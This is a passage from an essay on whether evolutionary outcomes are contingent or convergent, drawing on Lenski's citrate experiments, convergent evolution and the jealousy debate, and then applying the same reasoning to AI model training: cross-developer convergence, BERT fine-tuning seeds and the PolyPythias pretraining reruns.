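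The researchers also estimated how often single cells acquired the trait. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor. Its rate is therefore probably below 3 in 8.4 trillion, or 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation, because at that rate they would have found none only about 5 percent of the time. Clones that had already produced citrate users in a replay did so twice in 280 new cultures, a rate of about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two events. The clones acquired an unrelated mutation at the same rate as the ancestor, so they were not mutating faster in general.

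The researchers restarted only Ara–3, which they chose because it had evolved the trait. These restarts don't show how many of the other eleven populations had reached a similar state by generation 20,000.

### How the bacteria acquired the trait

In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) sequenced the genomes of 29 clones from Ara–3 and divided the history of citrate use into three stages. Potentiation was the accumulation of earlier mutations that made the trait possible. Actualization was the mutation that produced the first weak citrate users. Refinement was the later improvement that let them take over most of the population.

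Actualization is the easiest stage to identify. The *E. coli* gene *citT* encodes a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally switched on only when there is no oxygen. In one Ara–3 cell, a mutation duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters, which placed a second copy of *citT* beside another gene's promoter, the stretch of DNA that switches on the gene next to it. This promoter works when oxygen is present.

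The researchers tested this explanation by putting the new arrangement into a potentiated clone that could not use citrate. The clone gained only a weak ability to use it, and took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to begin growing on citrate. The researchers also isolated 13 bacteria that had descended from a citrate user but lost the trait, and all 13 had lost the duplication.

Refinement involved extra copies of the rearranged DNA. One early citrate user had nine copies in a row. When the researchers gave a potentiated clone many copies at once, it grew on citrate about as well as bacteria from generation 33,000. *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich, 2016) summarizes later work that also linked refinement to a mutation affecting another transporter. The mutation helps the cell recover succinate, a nutrient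 it gives up in exchange for citrate.

Potentiation was harder to trace because the mutations involved had no obvious effect by themselves. By generation 20,000, Ara–3 contained three main lineages. The one that eventually produced citrate users in the original population also did so most often in the replays, in 8 of 37 tested clones, compared with 2 of 97 and 2 of 55 in the other lineages. Blount and colleagues interpreted this as evidence of at least two potentiating mutations, one before the three lineages separated and another in the lineage with the highest rate.

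They also gave many copies of the rearranged DNA to the ancestor and to clones from each lineage. All of them could then grow on citrate, but the ancestor and the clones from the two less successful lineages grew poorly. This suggests epistasis, where a mutation's effect on fitness depends on which other mutations are present. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* argues that without epistasis, later changes would not depend on earlier ones and there would be no meaningful contingency.

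A new citrate user also had to survive competition from the rest of the population. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, studied why the trait took so long to evolve. According to the summary of their findings in Blount and colleagues' 2018 review, weak citrate use would have helped the ancestor slightly, but early mutations were improving growth on glucose so much that a rare citrate user could not have kept up. Those mutations then made weak citrate use harmful. Further mutations, some probably adaptations to acetate (a waste product of growth on glucose), made it slightly helpful again. By then the largest improvements on glucose had happened, so weak citrate users could last long enough to improve.

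So potentiation had at least two parts. Some earlier changes made citrate use easier to acquire or more effective, and competition slowed, which gave citrate users time to spread. The plate experiments could detect only the first part, because a new citrate user on a plate did not have to outcompete faster-growing neighbors for glucose day after day.

### The objection from direct selection

Van Hofwegen and colleagues argued that the trait was rare only because of how Lenski's laboratory grew the bacteria. They used direct selection, which means growing cells under conditions where only those with the desired trait can multiply. Some of their flasks had citrate as the only food. Others also had a little glucose or glycerol, enough for about six generations, and the researchers waited a week between transfers instead of a day.

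They obtained 46 independent citrate users, most of them within eleven weeks. The first useful mutations appeared in as few as 12 generations, and refinement took no more than 100. At least six descended from REL606, the strain Lenski used to found his populations. The genomes of four mutants had the same kinds of changes as Ara–3, including extra copies of *citT* and rearrangements that put it under a new promoter. The researchers concluded that the trait's rarity in Lenski's experiment was "an artifact of the experimental conditions and not a unique evolutionary event."

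The one-week interval between transfers probably made a large difference. The citrate user constructed in Blount's 2012 experiments needed more than 60 hours without glucose before it started growing on citrate. With daily transfers, it would have received fresh glucose long before then. In a flask left for a week, it would have several days to multiply while its competitors starved.

Direct selection is not the whole explanation, though, because Lenski's group had also kept the ancestor on citrate plates for weeks without it evolving to use citrate. Van Hofwegen's weekly transfers alternated growth with starvation, which may have given the bacteria more chances to accumulate several mutations in sequence, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

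In a 2018 review from Lenski's group, Blount and colleagues acknowledge that a recent study found more citrate users, but say that isolating them took "prolonged, intense, and focused selection." They still treat the trait in Ara–3 as contingent on earlier mutations. This is a fair reply to such results, because the claim they tested in 2008 was about differences between clones that evolved under the same conditions. But it doesn't support any broader claim that *E. coli* needs tens of thousands of generations to evolve citrate use.

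The disagreement is easier to resolve if we specify what citrate use is contingent on. The 2008 replays kept the conditions the same and changed the starting bacteria, so they provide evidence that citrate use was contingent on earlier mutations under those conditions. The direct-selection experiments started from ancestral or other ordinary strains and used different conditions, and they show that citrate use by descendants of those strains is also contingent on how the experimenter feeds them. Both claims can be true. Van Hofwegen and colleagues had predicted that the conditions, not potentiating mutations, caused the long delay, but the trait's rapid evolution under new conditions cannot show that earlier mutations were unimportant under the old ones.

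They also tried to evolve citrate use in a strain without the gene *citT*, and it was the only strain that never evolved it. The trait was contingent on that gene, at least within the time and conditions they allowed.

Restarts can also show that a surprising outcome was likely. In another of Lenski's populations, one early lineage reproduced more slowly than its rival but eventually replaced it. Woods and colleagues restarted evolution from four early clones, two from each lineage, and found that clones from the lineage that had won were more likely to acquire mutations with large benefits. They traced the difference to an interaction between mutations at two places in the genome. The result was therefore not mainly due to luck, even though someone comparing the lineages' early reproduction rates would have bet on the wrong one, much as Gould imagined an observer betting against *Pikaia*.

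Such restarts are still uncommon. Of 51 evolution experiments that Blount and colleagues surveyed in 2018, 35 compared parallel populations and only five restarted populations from different points in their past.

### Separating adaptation, chance and history

Two populations may end up different because they started out different or because different things happened to them along the way. In *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution* (1995), Michael Travisano and colleagues described a way to measure these effects separately. They took one clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. They founded three new populations from each clone and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on maltose instead.

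The founders had never been selected for growth on maltose, and they varied greatly in how well they grew on it. The design uses three comparisons:

- Adaptation is the change in the average across all the populations, because selection in the same environment should push them in the same direction.
- Chance is the variation among populations that descend from the same founder.
- History is the variation among the averages for different founders, beyond what chance would produce.

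The value for population j from founder i can be written as

yᵢⱼ = μ + hᵢ + cᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall average, hᵢ is the effect of founder i and cᵢⱼ is the effect of chance on that population. Chance and history correspond roughly to Beatty's senses of unpredictability and causal dependence.

Suppose a smaller experiment has three founders and two new populations from each, and measures both fitness and cell size. These numbers are invented and ignore measurement error:

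| Founder | Fitness before | Fitness after | Cell size before | Cell size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.14 and 1.18 | 0.60 | 0.62 and 0.66 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.18 and 1.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.94 |
| C | 1.20 | 1.22 and 1.26 | 1.20 | 1.18 and 1.22 |

Average fitness rises from 0.90 to 1.20, so the effect of adaptation is 0.30. The two populations from each founder differ by 0.04, which gives a variance of 0.0008 for chance. The averages for the three founders are 1.16, 1.20 and 1.24, and their variance is 0.0016. Because each average covers two populations, chance contributes half of 0.0008 to that variance, and subtracting it leaves 0.0012 for history. The founders' fitness originally had a variance of 0.09, so evolution has removed nearly 99 percent of the variation due to history.

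Cell size, by contrast, keeps most of its original variation. The average rises only from 0.90 to 0.92, and the variance due to chance is again 0.0008. The averages by founder are now 0.64, 0.92 and 1.20, which leaves a variance of about 0.078 for history after the same subtraction. Comparing only the final populations would show that they differ in size, but not that nearly all the difference was present at the start.

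Travisano and colleagues also found that populations reached similar fitness on maltose despite their different starting points, while history and chance had more influence on cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness. One trait can therefore look convergent and another contingent in the same set of replays. The fitness result also depends on the founders having diverged for only 2,000 generations. In their review of later experiments, Blount and colleagues conclude that selection erases differences less readily when populations have been apart longer or evolved in less similar environments.

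### From heat to cold

A larger experiment tested whether adaptation to heat affects how bacteria later adapt to cold. It began with 115 populations of *E. coli* that had evolved at 42.2 °C for 2,000 generations. According to Orgogozo, all of them became better at living in the heat, and together they had more than 1,000 mutations, most of which seemed to affect one of two systems. One involves the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and the other involves rho, a protein that helps end the copying. Populations with mutations in *rpoB*, a gene for part of the enzyme, seldom also had mutations in the *rho* gene.

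Batarseh, Batarseh and colleagues (2023), in *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress*, chose five clones with *rpoB* mutations and five with *rho* mutations. They founded six populations from each clone and twelve from the strain from before the heat experiment. All 72 populations then spent 1,000 generations at 19 °C, near the lower limit for the species.

Seven populations died out. The 65 survivors were on average 3.6 percent fitter in the cold than the original strain, but the advantage depended on their history. It was 6.4 percent for populations descended from *rho* clones, 1.0 percent for those descended from *rpoB* clones, and 3.4 percent for those that had not first evolved in the heat. The *rho* and *rpoB* populations also tended to acquire helpful mutations in different genes.

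Part of the fitness gap existed before the replay, when the *rpoB* clones had an average fitness of 0.954 in the cold, compared with 0.990 for the *rho* clones. Relative to their founders, the *rpoB* populations improved by 9 percent and the *rho* populations by 7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But the final gap remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the founders' fitness.

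Six of the seven extinct populations came from the two *rpoB* clones that had been least fit in the cold. The averages leave out those populations, so they probably understate how much the starting clone affected the outcome.

Other two-stage evolution experiments have found that history had less effect on genetic changes. In one, 16 *E. coli* populations adapted to four chemical environments before moving to a new one. Their histories affected later growth and fitness, but not which mutations they acquired. A yeast experiment likewise found no effect of history on later mutations, though history accounted for about half the variation in final fitness. The heat experiment may differ because its two groups of founders already had changes in basic systems that affect many genes, but that experiment alone can't establish this.

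### Ancient proteins

Biologists can use frozen bacteria to replay evolution only from 1988 onward. Joseph Thornton and his colleagues study much older changes by comparing the genes of living species, inferring the sequence of a protein in their common ancestor and making that protein in the laboratory. They can then alter it and test whether a known evolutionary change would have worked at that time. These experiments replay the history of a single molecule, without the animal or its environment.

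The glucocorticoid receptor is a protein through which vertebrates respond to the stress hormone cortisol. Its ancestor also responded to other hormones. Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton (2009), in *An epistatic ratchet constrains the direction of glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, reversed the mutations that had made the receptor specific to cortisol, but the resulting protein didn't work. Five later mutations had destabilized parts of the structure that the older form needed, so they had to be reversed as well. Reversing those five first brought no benefit, so selection for the old function would have been unlikely to restore it.

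The receptor's forward evolution had also depended on earlier mutations, some of which had no apparent effect on the ancestral receptor but allowed it to tolerate the later changes that made it specific to cortisol. Harms and Thornton (2014), in *Historical contingency and its biophysical basis in glucocorticoid receptor evolution*, screened thousands of variants of the ancestral protein for other mutations that could have made those changes tolerable. They recovered the historical mutations but found no alternatives. This is good evidence that the known route was contingent on rare mutations, but weaker evidence that cortisol specificity in general was, because a quite different set of changes might also have produced it.

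Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, used a design closer to Travisano's. They put several ancestral versions of BCL-2 family proteins, which help control whether a cell dies, through repeated rounds of mutation and selection. Replicates from the same ancestor could acquire different mutations by chance. But the starting point mattered more when the ancestors were more distantly related, and proteins from distant ancestors shared almost no new mutations even when the researchers selected them for the same ability.

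## Judging convergence without a replay

For most of life's history, biologists have no preserved ancestor from which to restart evolution, so they look for repetitions that have already happened, such as separate lineages that moved into similar surroundings. Each lineage serves as a rough replay, although nobody chose the ancestors or controlled the conditions. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, argue that under the right conditions such cases are valid natural experiments, which can support conclusions about how stable an outcome would be if history had gone differently. They also criticize enthusiasts for convergence for lumping together cases with different causes.

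### Conway Morris's case and Gould's

Simon Conway Morris, who had helped to redescribe the Burgess animals, became the best-known opponent of Gould's conclusion. He titled his 2003 book *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*. As Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026) summarize his view in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, evolution is like a drop of water that gravity pulls along the easiest path to the ocean. He argues that life on Earth has a finite set of niches, which pose a finite set of engineering problems, each with only a few good solutions. Selection should therefore keep finding the same solutions, whatever accidents happen on the way.

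His main evidence is how often similar traits have evolved separately. Orgogozo gives some of the counts. At least 49 animal lineages have evolved organs that detect light. These organs fall into six types, from simple patches of light-sensitive cells to camera eyes, and each type has evolved at least five times. Thirteen kinds of Australian marsupial have counterparts among the placental mammals elsewhere, including a wolf, an anteater and a flying squirrel. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (Scossa, Bulut and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 61 separate origins of C4 photosynthesis, which concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf, and at least 66 of CAM, in which plants take in carbon dioxide at night and so lose less water. Both adaptations are complicated, so complexity alone does not stop a trait from evolving repeatedly.

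A defender of Gould can reply that these are counts of successes. To estimate how likely a trait is to evolve, we also need to know how many lineages met the same conditions without evolving it, and we usually don't. Bats, which are placental mammals, evolved powered flight, but no marsupial did. Orgogozo says that New Zealand's shrubs with tiny leaves and a dense mesh of stems grow nowhere else. She also warns that biologists tend to pick striking examples of convergence first and then look for a shared environment to explain them, which can mislead them. The snow flea, a tiny animal that lives on the surface of snow, is black, even though white fur and feathers in snowy places look like an obvious case of selection for camouflage.

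Gould also distinguished "convergence", in which similar traits arise through different developmental mechanisms, from "parallelism", in which they arise through a mechanism both lineages inherited. An inherited mechanism can make one outcome much easier to reach than others. Repetition is then evidence of the ancestor's influence as well as the power of selection, as in McConwell and Currie's comparison of color vision in quokkas and primates.

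Scossa and colleagues doubt that biologists can draw a sharp line between the two. They attribute repeated evolution to selection, constraint and genetic drift, often in combination, and say it is very difficult to tell which caused a given case. Stayton (2015) finds in *What does convergent evolution mean?* that researchers define, measure and test convergence inconsistently, which undermines what they infer about the limits on evolution.

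### Fish in poisonous springs

The field study by Tobler and colleagues avoids some of these problems by measuring how much convergence occurred in lineages that faced the same poison, hydrogen sulfide. It stops cells from using oxygen and kills most animals at very low concentrations, but small livebearing fishes of the family Poeciliidae have colonized sulfide-rich springs many times. The researchers compared ten of these spring lineages with ten close relatives from nearby water without sulfide. The spring lineages belong to five genera and span more than 40 million years of divergence.

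They measured the activity of 11,390 genes in the gills of 118 fish. For each of the 45 possible pairs of spring lineages, they fitted two models of evolution to each gene. In one model, the gene's typical level of activity is the same in the two spring lineages as in the fish from ordinary water. In the other, the two spring lineages share a different level. The gene counted as a convergent shift for that pair if the second model fitted significantly better.

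Across the 45 pairs, the number of convergent shifts ranged from 0 to 412, and the pair with the most came from two different genera. Some genes shifted in as many as 38 pairs, and the most consistent ones included several involved in breaking down hydrogen sulfide.

Tobler and colleagues had predicted that pairs would converge more if they were closely related or lived in similar springs. They described each spring with 24 measurements of its water and climate. Pairs whose springs differed more converged less (coefficient −0.34, 95 percent interval −0.51 to −0.17). Relatedness had no clear effect (coefficient 0.13, interval −0.22 to 0.44).

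Lineages may fail to converge partly because their conditions differed. All seven habitats are sulfide springs, but they differed in temperature, acidity and rainfall, and those differences partly predict how much the fish diverged. A biologist who overlooked them would assume the lineages had evolved under the same conditions, and would therefore overestimate contingency.

Tobler and colleagues go further and conclude that the peculiarities of single lineages are unlikely to be accidents. A correlation can't establish that, as they partly concede. The ten lineages come from only seven springs, and the main environmental contrast is between the five springs in Mexico and the two in Florida and the Dominican Republic, so a few sites may account for much of the result. The fish were also wild, so some of the shared gene activity could be a direct reaction to the water rather than an evolved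 change, though earlier work on one of the species suggests that inherited differences matter more than direct reactions.

As in Lenski's bacteria, the amount of convergence depends on the level of description. Three of the species live in the same spring and have very similar gene activity, but genome scans found little sign of shared genetic changes.

### Why related lineages are not independent trials

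The result for relatedness is unusual. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, a paper on animal communication, gives the standard expectation that convergence becomes less likely as lineages become more distantly related, because their starting points differ more. Tobler and colleagues suggest that the fish are an exception because hydrogen sulfide attacks cellular machinery that nearly all animals inherited from ancient ancestors, and the pathway that removes it is just as old. Even distantly related fish would therefore have started with much the same machinery and pathway.

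Shared inheritance of this sort is easy to overlook. Orgogozo describes 17 species of mosquito, five of which evolved strong resistance to a class of insecticides through the same change in one protein, from the amino acid glycine to serine. Several DNA sequences code for glycine. The five resistant species had one that was a single letter away from coding for serine, while the other twelve species would have needed two changes. Someone who studied only the resistant mosquitoes would see five independent origins of resistance and miss the inherited sequence that made them possible.

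All known life has a common origin, so no two evolutionary events are completely independent. How much this matters depends on where the imagined replay begins. If it begins with the most recent common ancestor of the lineages, whatever they inherited from that ancestor is part of the starting state, and they can reasonably be treated as separate trials after they split. If it begins earlier, the ancestor is one of many possible outcomes, and all its descendants share the effects of the chance events that shaped it. For example, we can learn a good deal from the 61 origins of C4 photosynthesis about what to expect of plants that already photosynthesize, but almost nothing about whether photosynthesis would evolve again.

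A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the cost:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of lineages, ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them, and n_eff is the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. With 61 lineages, n_eff would be about 8.7 if ρ were 0.1 and about two if ρ were 0.5. Adding more lineages helps only up to a point, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ.

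The formula assumes that every pair is equally correlated, which is never true of a real family tree. Biologists usually build the tree into their statistical models instead. Tobler and colleagues did so because their 45 pairs came from only ten lineages, each of which appeared in nine pairs.

### Traits that evolved only once

Repeated evolution is good evidence that a trait is convergent, at least from the lineages' shared starting point. A single origin is weaker evidence of contingency, because the first lineage to evolve a trait may prevent others from succeeding with it.

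Suppose 20 lineages each get one chance, in turn, to evolve a trait. Each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success if the trait is hard and a 50 percent chance if it is easy. The table gives the probability of seeing exactly one origin when the lineages do not affect each other, and when the first success fills the niche and blocks all later ones.

| | Hard trait | Easy trait |
|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 38% | 0.002% |
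| Complete blocking | 64% | Almost 100% |

Without blocking, a single origin is overwhelming evidence that the trait is hard to evolve. With complete blocking, it is slight evidence that the trait is easy to evolve, because a hard one might not have evolved at all. We therefore can't interpret a single origin without some idea of how strong the blocking was. Ten origins among the 20 lineages would be easier to interpret, because they would rule out complete blocking and would be millions of times more likely for an easy trait than for a hard one.

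*Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff, 2026) applies this reasoning to the use of light for energy, which is known to have evolved only twice. One system uses chlorophyll and a large cluster of proteins, while the other uses a single small protein with a pigment called retinal. The researchers modeled how much energy each system could extract per unit mass of protein at different light levels. The chlorophyll system did better in dim light and the retinal system in bright light, with the crossover at about 186 micromoles of photons per square meter per second.

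A third system would probably be inefficient when it first appeared, so it would lose to one of the two existing systems at any light level. The second system must have faced a similar obstacle. Burnetti and colleagues think that retinal came first and that chlorophyll gained a foothold because, unlike retinal, it could also power the conversion of carbon dioxide into living matter. They mention Darwin's related suggestion that if life originated again now, the new living matter would be eaten at once.

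The model makes blocking plausible, but it does not estimate how often a third system for using light would arise if the niche were empty. Such a system could be hard to evolve even in an empty niche, and existing systems could make it harder.

A trait may also look unique because the other lineages that had it have died out. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of plastids, the structures in which plant and algal cells photosynthesize. Plastids evolved from free-living bacteria over a billion years ago, and an amoeba, *Paulinella*, acquired something very similar from different bacteria within the past 140 million years. Until biologists recognized this second origin, they believed that plastids had evolved directly from free-living bacteria only once. Only three photosynthetic species of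 *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three species had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never have learned of the second origin.

Such small groups are common. Mills and colleagues cite the paleontologist Geerat Vermeij, who looked at innovations that had evolved repeatedly and fairly recently. Of the groups with a fossil record that had evolved these innovations, between 50 and 75 percent contained five or fewer species.

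A single origin is stronger evidence of contingency when we know it depended on an unlikely event. The spread of mammals after an asteroid impact is better evidence than the uniqueness of any one mammal, because we have separate reasons to think the asteroid could have missed.

### Was sexual jealousy bound to evolve?

Evolutionary psychologists have only one human lineage to study, and their explanation of sexual jealousy shows what they can and can't learn from it. In the usual account, a man, unlike a woman, couldn't be certain which children were his, so if he was indifferent to his partner's infidelity, he risked spending years providing for another man's children. A woman who was also indifferent risked losing her partner's help to a rival. People who felt distress at signs of infidelity, and acted on it, therefore left more descendants.

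This account combines a claim about how jealousy works today with a claim that it spread because it helped our ancestors reproduce. Neither claim implies that jealousy was bound to evolve. To test whether it was, we would need replays that start from a chosen point, such as the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, and vary the conditions that supposedly favored jealousy, such as long childhoods and fathers who provide food. If jealousy evolved in nearly all the populations with those conditions and in few of the others, it would be convergent given those conditions. Testing whether fathers were bound to provide food would require replays from an earlier point.

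Without such an experiment, researchers compare species. Males of many birds, insects and mammals guard their mates from rivals, and this behavior has evolved separately many times. That is good evidence that selection often favors guarding when a mate's infidelity would reduce a male's reproductive success. But a male dragonfly that holds on to a female after mating need not feel anything like human jealousy, so the evidence is for a much broader trait than jealousy. Comparisons with our closest relatives are more relevant, but there are only a few species of great ape, and they share much of their evolutionary history.

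Intelligence also seems convergent if it is defined broadly as problem-solving, but technology like ours has appeared only once. Mills and colleagues note that crows and octopuses use tools, although the last ancestor that octopuses shared with mammals was probably a tiny marine worm. They add that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives before our species took over the niche. A motive that only humans have today may be unique for the same reason, so its uniqueness is not good evidence that it was an accident.

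The other substitute is comparison across cultures. Anthropologists have described jealousy in very different societies. Psychologists have asked people in several countries whether a partner's sexual or emotional infidelity would upset them more, and men have tended to choose sexual infidelity more often than women. The evolutionary account predicts this difference, although its size varies from country to country. Researchers can also ask whether jealousy is stronger where fathers do more for their children.

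Critics object that none of this can replace a controlled repetition. Neighboring societies borrow customs from each other and descend from common ancestors, which anthropologists call Galton's problem. For a replay that starts before the common ancestors of all living people, the correlation between societies is close to 1 for any inherited motive, so even 200 societies count as little more than one trial. The conditions in which those societies live were also not assigned by an experimenter. People might also give the same survey answers if jealousy came from a general fear of losing an attachment, combined with what each culture teaches men and women about sex.

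Defenders of the evolutionary theory of jealousy reply that geologists and cosmologists can't rerun history either, and instead test their theories by deriving predictions that rival theories don't make. The difference in jealousy between men and women was such a prediction. Defenders can also say that their theory is about what jealousy is for, not whether it was inevitable. This distinction is sound, since the ability to use citrate was plainly useful to Lenski's bacteria and spread through the population by selection, yet it appeared in under 1 percent of the replays that started from the later clones.

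The reply works for claims about the function of jealousy, which researchers can still test against rival explanations. It doesn't support the claim that jealousy was bound to evolve, but the critics can't show that jealousy was an accident either.

### Agreement among AI models from different developers

AI models from different developers offer another set of natural repetitions. Suppose four other companies release repair assistants, and all four also end most of their answers with a question. This would not by itself show that any good repair assistant would develop the habit, because the companies may have trained on the same public forums or used the same published recipe for post-training. One of them may also have trained its model on transcripts from another company's model and copied the habit directly.

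Copying of this kind happens in biology too. Pea aphids, gall midges and spider mites can all make carotenoid pigments, which is rare in animals. Orgogozo counts this as three separate origins, but each lineage acquired the necessary genes from fungi instead of evolving the chemistry on its own.

As with related species, the models' shared training is a problem for some questions and not for others. If the repair company wants to know whether one more model trained on the same forums with the same recipe would have the habit, agreement among the existing models is useful evidence. It is poor evidence about models trained on other text or by other methods, because none of the five was trained that way. If the correlation between models were 0.5, the five would count as only 1.7 independent trials.

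Disagreement can be more informative. If one of the five models lacks the habit, the text and methods all five share were not enough to produce it.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found one kind of agreement that begins before post-training. They studied two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. For each family, they tested the base model, which had only been pretrained, and checkpoints from three later stages. They gave the models 15 tasks with random answers, such as rolling a die or choosing a digit from 0 to 9. Each answer began with one of 100 openings, ranging from "Probably:" to a joke about a mystical orb, and the researchers collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

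In the base models, the choice of opening had a large effect. One opening might make 7 the most common digit and another might favor 1. After fine-tuning on sample answers, nearly all the openings gave about the same distribution of answers. That distribution closely resembled one the base model had already produced for a particular opening. The later stages mostly put more probability on the same favored answers.

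The researchers then searched the distributions from one family's base model for the one closest to the other family's average distribution after fine-tuning. As the second family went through post-training, its answers became concentrated on those that were likely under the matched distribution. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the distribution a model settles on depends on the task and the data rather than on the particular model.

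The researchers describe the borrowed distribution as a prediction, but their search for it used the second family's behavior after fine-tuning. With 100 openings to choose from, some resemblance at that stage was likely. The later stages are a fairer test because the search did not use them, although each of those models started from the fine-tuned one and so would be expected to resemble it. The method also worked less well when there were many possible answers. For numbers from 1 to 500, probability did not concentrate as expected, and for open-ended tasks such as naming a random color, they could not find a matching distribution in the base model.

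The two families are also not fully independent. Samanta and colleagues call the second family's post-training "completely independent", but the Allen Institute for AI developed the post-training for both families, and OLMo 2's largely followed the Tulu 3 recipe. The base models come from different developers, but both were trained on large collections of public web text, which contain many of the same human habits in choosing "random" numbers. The result is therefore evidence that models trained on similar text, with similar post-training, converge on similar answers. Testing which matters more would require changing one and keeping the other fixed.

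## Training again from the start with a new random seed

Models from different companies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but a developer can repeat its own training program with a new seed, which changes only the initial weights and the order of the data. If the repair company trains ten models this way and all ten end their answers with a question, the habit probably doesn't depend much on either. It could still depend on anything the ten runs had in common.

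These reruns resemble Lenski's twelve parallel populations more than Gould's rewound tape, since each run starts over instead of resuming partway through an earlier one. But Lenski's populations all descended from one strain, while each run from scratch gets its own random weights. Researchers come closer to his design when they fine-tune one pretrained model several times with new seeds, since those runs all start from the same weights. Another pretrained model might give a different result.

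### One hundred copies of BERT

Much of the early evidence came from fine-tuning, which takes far less computation than pretraining. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on a large set of sentence pairs to decide whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second. On new pairs of the same kind, all 100 models had accuracies between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

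The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs that require attention to grammar. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. On pairs like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent. McCoy and colleagues think this is probably because the loss has many low points of similar depth that training can reach about equally easily, so small differences at the start decide where each model ends up.

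D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently on other kinds of data. The data and the loss then don't fully determine the model's behavior, and the seed helps determine the rest.

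*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up on the 100 BERTs that found one group that used grammar with some success and another that mostly matched words. The two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, so they seem to differ in strategy and not just in degree.

Other studies found that much of the variation in scores is harmless, but it can still mislead researchers who compare methods. Picard, in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained 10,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Their accuracy ranged from 89.01 to 90.83 percent, with a mean of 90.02 percent and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Picard notes that computer-vision researchers would widely regard a gap as large as the one between the best and worst seeds as a real improvement. Anyone who tries many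 seeds and reports only the best result can therefore make a method seem better than it is.

Runs may also differ in score because of which questions are in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs of the smaller model and 2.24 points between runs of the larger one. But the smaller model's best 15 percent of seeds on one set of questions beat the average by only 0.09 points on another set. The paper estimates that with an unlimited supply of questions, the standard deviations would be 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. The larger model's runs therefore differed in quality, while the smaller model's runs were nearly equal in quality and differed mainly in which questions they happened to get right.

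### Fifty pretraining runs

Fine-tuning runs can't show how chance affects pretraining, when a model learns most of its language. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) therefore repeated pretraining. It added nine runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights) to Pythia, a family of open models with one published run at each size. This makes ten seeds per size and fifty runs in total. Each run trained on the Pile, a collection of English documents containing 300 billion tokens, in 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens, and saved 154 checkpoints.

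The program shuffles the documents before it packs them into sequences of about 2,000 tokens, so a new seed changes both the order of the text and which documents end up side by side. Because the seed also controls the initial weights, these runs can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the data order.

On standard tests such as school science questions, models of the same size had about the same average accuracy whatever their seed, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. On the hardest tests every model was guessing, so their similar scores are weak evidence of stability.

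The timing of learning also largely converged across runs. Scores began to rise around step 1,000. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the models' internal states came to encode information such as parts of speech, and over the following 90,000 steps the models settled on most of their final answers. The researchers also fitted a model that sorted checkpoints into five stages based on statistics of their weights. Runs with 160 million weights moved from the second stage to the third at about step 18,000, with a standard deviation of only 800 steps.

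Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, were outliers. Both had loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss) and ended with unusually low accuracy. They were also the only runs that slipped back to earlier stages. They left the usual sequence well before their scores fell. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final score reliably, so the method would not save much computing.

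Both outliers were models of the largest size, but this is weak evidence that larger models are less stable. If two of the fifty runs had gone wrong at random, they would have been the same size about 18 percent of the time (9/49). The rule for identifying outliers could also miss failures when several runs of the same size failed. It flagged runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on a test. If three of the ten runs at one size had failed equally badly while the other seven scored alike, each failure would have been only about 1.5 standard deviations from the average, and the rule would have flagged none of them.

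### The same average with different answers

Two models can each answer 60 percent of the questions correctly without answering the same ones correctly. To measure agreement on individual answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each model picks each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

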